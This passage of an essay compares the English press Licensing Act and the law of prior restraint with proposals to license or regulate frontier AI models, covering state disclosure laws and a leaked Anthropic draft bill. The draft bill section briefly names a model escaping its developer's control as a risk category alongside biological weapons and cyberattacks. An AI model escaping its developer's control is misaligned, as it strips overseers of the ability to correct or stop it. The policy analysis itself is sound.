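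- Somebody else should inspect the enforcers. Royal messengers could search Stationers' houses after 1662, but the public had no regular account of whom the Company had searched and whom it had left alone. A yearly list of inspections, including those that found nothing, would make favouritism easier to spot.
- Exemptions should follow a general rule that anyone can meet. Streater's did not. The European Union gave models already on the market in August 2025 two extra years to comply with its rules, which is general in form, but only existing developers could benefit. A time limit makes such an advantage tolerable.
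- The law should expire unless legislators renew it. The Licensing Act began with a life of two years, and in 1695 its opponents could end a monopoly just by refusing to extend it. The drawback is that companies can lobby at every renewal, and an Act may lapse because Parliament is busy with something else, as the Licensing Act did in 1679. A term of perhaps five years would leave time to collect evidence between one vote and the next.

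## Punishment after publication

Parliament let the Licensing Act lapse more or less by accident in 1679 and deliberately in 1695. Both times, English printers could publish without permission, but the government could prosecute them afterwards. California, New York and Illinois now treat frontier models similarly. Developers need no permission to release one, but the largest must publish safety plans and report accidents or face fines.

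### Six years without licensers

In May 1679 Charles II abruptly ended a session of Parliament to stop a bill that would have kept his Catholic brother James off the throne. The Licensing Act, which was awaiting renewal, expired. Large numbers of pamphlets, petitions and newspapers about the succession followed. Robertson (2020), in *Habermas and the English Public Sphere Reconsidered*, thinks the political crisis did as much as the end of licensing to cause this increase, and that the same was true of the increase in print in the 1640s.

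The government could still prosecute printers after publication, so their freedom depended on judges and juries. In 1680 judges fined the bookseller Benjamin Harris £500 and sent him to the pillory for selling a pamphlet about the succession. Lord Chief Justice William Scroggs signed search warrants so broad that the Commons cited two of them when it impeached him. From late 1682 the king's supporters controlled the choice of London's juries, and within about a year most of the opposition newspapers had closed. Charles had nearly silenced the opposition press by punishment alone before Parliament revived licensing in 1685.

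### The Commons' reasons as a whole

In January 1695 a Commons committee recommended renewing the Act again. Deazley recounts that the House rejected this on 11 February without anyone asking for a count of votes. The Lords put the Act back into the bill. On 17 April the Commons approved eighteen reasons for refusing it, the Lords gave way the next day, and the Act expired on 3 May.

Twelve of the Commons' eighteen reasons against the Act, in the journal on British History Online, concern trade and property. The eleventh, for example, is that master printers had to hire journeymen even when they had no work for them. Only two, on the licenser's fee and the undefined word "offensive", are about licensing itself. Three more deal with searches, John Streater's exemption, and penalties, which the Commons thought excessive because judges could impose any punishment short of death or mutilation.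 The remaining reason, which the Commons put first, is that the Act had failed to stop seditious printing.

The Commons never claimed that people had a right to print. The Victorian historian Thomas Macaulay concluded that they had ended licensing without considering whether it was right, and many historians have agreed with him. Deazley also thinks the Commons' arguments had little to do with free speech.

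Robertson disagrees, and points to what members were reading and hearing. In December 1694 John Locke circulated a memorandum against the Act among his friends in Parliament, and it included an argument about liberty. Locke thought people should be free to print whatever they might say aloud, and should answer for it in the same way if they broke the law. He wrote that gagging someone in case he talked heresy made no more sense than locking up everyone who might commit a crime. He also warned that a licenser might judge it heresy to say that the earth moves. In January 1694 a member of Parliament had told Edmund Bohun, a former licenser, that one side of the House opposed any restraint on the press.

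Bohun's dismissal cannot have helped the case for licensing. In January 1693 he approved a pamphlet that based William and Mary's right to the throne on conquest, and he lost his post seventeen days later. Historians usually attribute the pamphlet to Charles Blount, who was campaigning against licensing and probably meant it as a trap.

Robertson is convincing about Locke and his friends, but less so about the House as a whole. The Commons were writing to persuade the Lords, who included the bishops, so they may have thought complaints about books rotting in the customs house would work better than an argument for liberty. But the same Commons were considering Clarke's bill, which would have kept licensing for religion, law and politics. Members who wanted a free press could probably win a majority only by joining those who wanted cheaper books.

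### Libel, warrants and a tax

A month after the Act expired, the Lords Justices, who governed while William III was abroad, declared that seditious libel was still a crime. Seditious libel meant, roughly, writing that brought the government into contempt, whether or not it was true. The jury normally decided only whether the defendant had published the words and what they referred to, and the judge decided whether they were seditious. Parliament gave that decision to juries in 1792.

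Historians disagree about how much power officials lost when licensing ended in 1695. Deazley follows an earlier historian, Laurence Hanson, who thought the secretaries of state kept all their powers, including the power to issue arrest warrants. Robertson cites advice that the government's chief lawyers gave the Archbishop of Canterbury in May 1695. They said officials could no longer get a general warrant to search houses for presses, and needed specific information given on oath. In 1662, by contrast, a warrant had let Roger L'Estrange search any house for any seditious or unlicensed work. When government lawyers collected old warrants in 1763 to defend their treatment of the politician John Wilkes, most of those they found at least named the publication. Officials could still arrest a printer after 1695, but it was harder for them to search the whole trade for evidence of an offence.

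The punishments could be terrible. The crown executed John Matthews, a nineteen-year-old printer's apprentice, for a pamphlet supporting the exiled Stuarts. But prosecutions were fairly rare in the first fifteen years, and Robert Stephens, the government's Messenger of the Press, could not keep up with everything being published.

Churchmen and ministers kept trying to regain some control. Deazley counts twelve attempts at new press legislation over the next ten years, only one of which became law, an Act against blasphemy. In 1696 George Ridpath, owner of the newspaper the *Flying Post*, argued against a return to licensing. He claimed that the wait for a licence had ruined the market for lawful books and driven booksellers to seditious ones, which sold better. Four years later Lewis Maidwell proposed a register of every title before printing, kept by an official who "is not to read the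 Paper or Book". Locke had suggested something similar, a ban on selling any book without the printer's or bookseller's name on it. The person named would answer for the contents unless he could produce whoever had given him the text.

Parliament found it easier to agree on a tax. From 1712 newspaper publishers paid a penny for each copy printed on a whole sheet and a halfpenny for each copy on a half sheet, plus a shilling for each advertisement. *The Spectator* doubled its price to twopence and closed that December. But publishers soon found that a paper of a sheet and a half counted as a pamphlet, which was taxed at two shillings a sheet on only one copy of the edition. The tax on a thousand copies was more than £4 for a one-sheet newspaper but about three shillings for the longer paper. Parliament did not close this loophole until 1725. The tax lasted until 1855 and hurt cheap papers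 most because it was a larger share of their price.

### How free was the press after 1695?

Robertson counted titles in the standard catalogue of early English printing. He included reprints and works from every country, so his totals are higher than counts of new British books.

| Year | Titles |
|---|---|
| 1670 | 1,434 |
| 1675 | 1,372 |
| 1687 | 1,457 |
| 1691–94, yearly average | 1,749 |
| 1715 | 3,001 |
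| 1718 | 2,112 |

Newspapers grew faster than these figures suggest, because the catalogue counts a newspaper as one title however often it appeared. In 1642, 64 periodicals produced 367 issues. In 1700, half as many periodicals produced four times as many issues, and by 1710, 19 periodicals produced more than 2,300. Printers also set up in provincial towns, which had had hardly any presses, and the number of printers there grew faster than the population.

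The historian John Feather thinks it is nonsense to suppose that England suddenly had a free press in the modern sense when the Act expired in 1695, and the literary scholar Thomas Keymer doubts that people in the trade felt any safer. Robertson replies that the right comparison is with the years before 1695. Locke first mentioned his *Reasonableness of Christianity* in a letter a week after the Act expired, and the book was soon in print. That summer a secretary of state complained that London "swarmes with seditious Pamphletts". In 1697 a Middlesex grand jury formally accused Locke's book, but nobody punished him.

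It is hard to say how much of the growth came from the end of licensing. Output was already rising before 1695, and a 1694 law requiring an election at least every three years gave people more to argue about. When Parliament extended the maximum gap between elections to seven years in 1716, the number of titles fell. Scotland kept its own censorship, yet its printing trade also flourished in the 1690s. The end of licensing probably made the largest difference to what people dared to print, such as attacks on the doctrine of the Trinity, and to where they could print it.

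### Blackstone and the hydrogen bomb

The jurist William Blackstone turned this compromise into a principle in the 1760s. Liberty of the press, he wrote, consists in "laying no previous restraints upon publications". He argued that a licenser made one man's opinions the test of everyone's, but that people who published something criminal had to accept the consequences. His definition gave printers no protection once they had published. In 1800 James Madison objected that a government could suppress the press just as well by punishing printers after publication, as Charles II had shown.

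American courts came to restrict both prior restraint and punishment after publication, but they are more suspicious of prior restraint. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges shut down "scandalous" newspapers. The Court still allowed prior restraint in a few cases, such as stopping a newspaper from printing when troopships would sail in wartime.

The exceptions mattered in June 1971, when The New York Times began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. A judge stopped the series for fifteen days while the case went through the courts. The Supreme Court then ruled, six to three, that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. Justice Potter Stewart's test was whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country or its people.

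The government had more success with technical information. In March 1979 it asked a federal judge in Wisconsin to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. But under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information on the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide. He still blocked it because it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, and he thought wrongly allowing publication would be far worse than wrongly delaying it.

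That September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, which contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November. No higher court ever ruled on Warren's decision, so it is unsettled whether the decision was legally sound. The order kept Morland's article out of print for about six months, but it could not stop others from reaching the same conclusions.

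### Would a licence for models be a prior restraint?

Opponents of licensing argue that a model is a way of publishing and receiving information, so requiring permission to release one is what Blackstone called "previous restraint". When the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed a licensing bill in 2024, Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called it "unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional". In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz replied that he had expected this from Cato and wanted critics who could tell a hopeless bill from a merely doubtful one.

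Some case law supports the opponents. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that requiring an export licence for encryption software was an unconstitutional prior restraint on a mathematician who wanted to publish his code. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court could rule again.

Supporters answer that a licence would regulate what a model can do, not what its developer wants to say. Hardly anyone can learn anything by reading a trillion weights. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that code can be speech, but allowed the order because the program also worked as a tool. Aircraft makers need certificates before they sell a plane, and this is not generally seen as censoring their engineers.

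A licence can also survive a legal challenge if officials follow the right procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system of approving films before cinemas could show them. The Court held that a film board that wants to stop a film must go to court itself, prove its case there and get a quick decision. English licensers met none of these conditions. A licence for models that covered only help with mass-casualty weapons and included these safeguards would have a reasonable chance in an American court. One that tested models for offensive opinions, as China's approval process does, would almost certainly fail.

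A government can attach conditions to training data it pays for or holds on its own computers, so most of the scheme proposed by Bloomfield and colleagues looks legally safe. But if a private scientist used her own money to measure what makes a virus more dangerous, making her get a board's approval before publishing would be a clear prior restraint. The government would have to defend it with an argument like the one Warren accepted in 1979. The rule needed for the most dangerous data would therefore be the most legally doubtful. A law requiring developers to remove a subject from publicly available data would also be open to challenge, since it would resemble a list of forbidden books.

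In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted foreign access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without any of these safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export-control law. The Cato Institute complained that the administration had given no public explanation. A recent executive order had planned only a voluntary testing programme. The newsletter Hyperdimensional quotes the order's passage on mandatory licensing and "preclearance", which should have reassured Anthropic.

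### State laws on plans and accidents

Under California's SB 53, the largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model before or when they release it. They have 15 days to tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident, and one day to tell the authorities if a life is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

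New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting incidents, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

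These laws resemble Locke's and Maidwell's proposals more than the Licensing Act. An official learns who is responsible and what they have promised, but does not decide whether the product may be released. The laws punish a developer for breaking its promises or hiding an accident, even if nobody was hurt. They mostly leave compensation for harm to the ordinary law of negligence and defective products.

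Disclosure laws can have constitutional problems too. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined hate speech and misinformation, because the requirement forced them to take positions on disputed questions. A law requiring reports on whether a model helps people make nerve agents should be easier to defend.

A $1 million fine is small for the largest companies. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. The fine may matter less than the published framework, which a court could use as evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

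### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

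The Commerce Department would have to prove this in federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would check developers' models and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The bill would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

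These terms would put the burden on the government, as the Pentagon Papers ruling did. They would also have prevented the sudden order of June 2026, and that may be part of their purpose. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes the draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself after being targeted by a "capricious executive branch".

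Hashim's detailed objections are strong. The judge would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The draft would require the judge to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not how leaving the model available could cause harm. Evaluators could certify themselves, so Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, the main rival bill in Congress, on company security, escaped models and AI systems that do AI research.

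The draft is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier position. Quartz (2026) reported that in June the company said states should keep their rules unless Congress passed something at least as strict as its own proposal. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him as also saying that only a few congressional offices had received the draft and that it left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz replies that people circulate a bill to show what they are asking for.

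The word "imminent" may be the draft's worst defect. Suppose a developer published the weights of a model that could guide someone through the year of work needed to make a dangerous virus. The danger might not count as imminent on the day of release, and by the time it did, an order against the developer would be useless.

### Harm that nobody can undo

In 1699 an anonymous writer made the general objection that laws punishing authors act only "when the Infection is propagated to a considerable Degree", while a licenser stops it at the source. In 1714 the pamphleteer John Oldmixon gave the usual answer, that pamphlets work slowly, a reply can spoil their effect, and the state knows where to find the printer. He was far more worried about halfpenny ballads, which could stir up a crowd by their titles alone.

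Oldmixon's answer suits AI systems whose effects are slow and reversible. If a company's chatbot gives bad medical advice, people can trace the company, sue it and make it correct the model. The answer fails if an AI system helps someone release a virus, because the harm spreads quickly and can't be reversed.

The threat of punishment can still prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to avoid one. But no company can pay more than it has. Suppose a release has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million, so a careful society would want the developer to spend up to that much to remove the risk. A developer worth $10 billion can lose at most that amount, so its own expected loss is only $1 million, and the law gives it about a hundredth of the incentive it should have.

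Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts award extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, and that developers be required to carry insurance. An insurer would have to price the risk in advance, which would make it a kind of private licenser. Both proposals would work better with incident reports, because courts and insurers can only act on near misses they know about.

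Advance control is therefore easiest to justify for the few acts that nobody can reverse, such as publishing the weights of a model that gives real help with biological weapons, or the data that would train a model to do so. It will not always work even for these, as happened with the hydrogen bomb article. But a six-month delay is worth having if people use it to prepare a defence.

California's law leaves no time for such a check, because a developer can publish its report and its weights on the same day. Legislators could instead require developers to give notice, perhaps thirty days, before publishing the weights of a model above a set level of ability. The release would go ahead unless officials persuaded a judge to stop it, and the judge would consider how severe and how reversible the harm would be, as well as how soon it would come.
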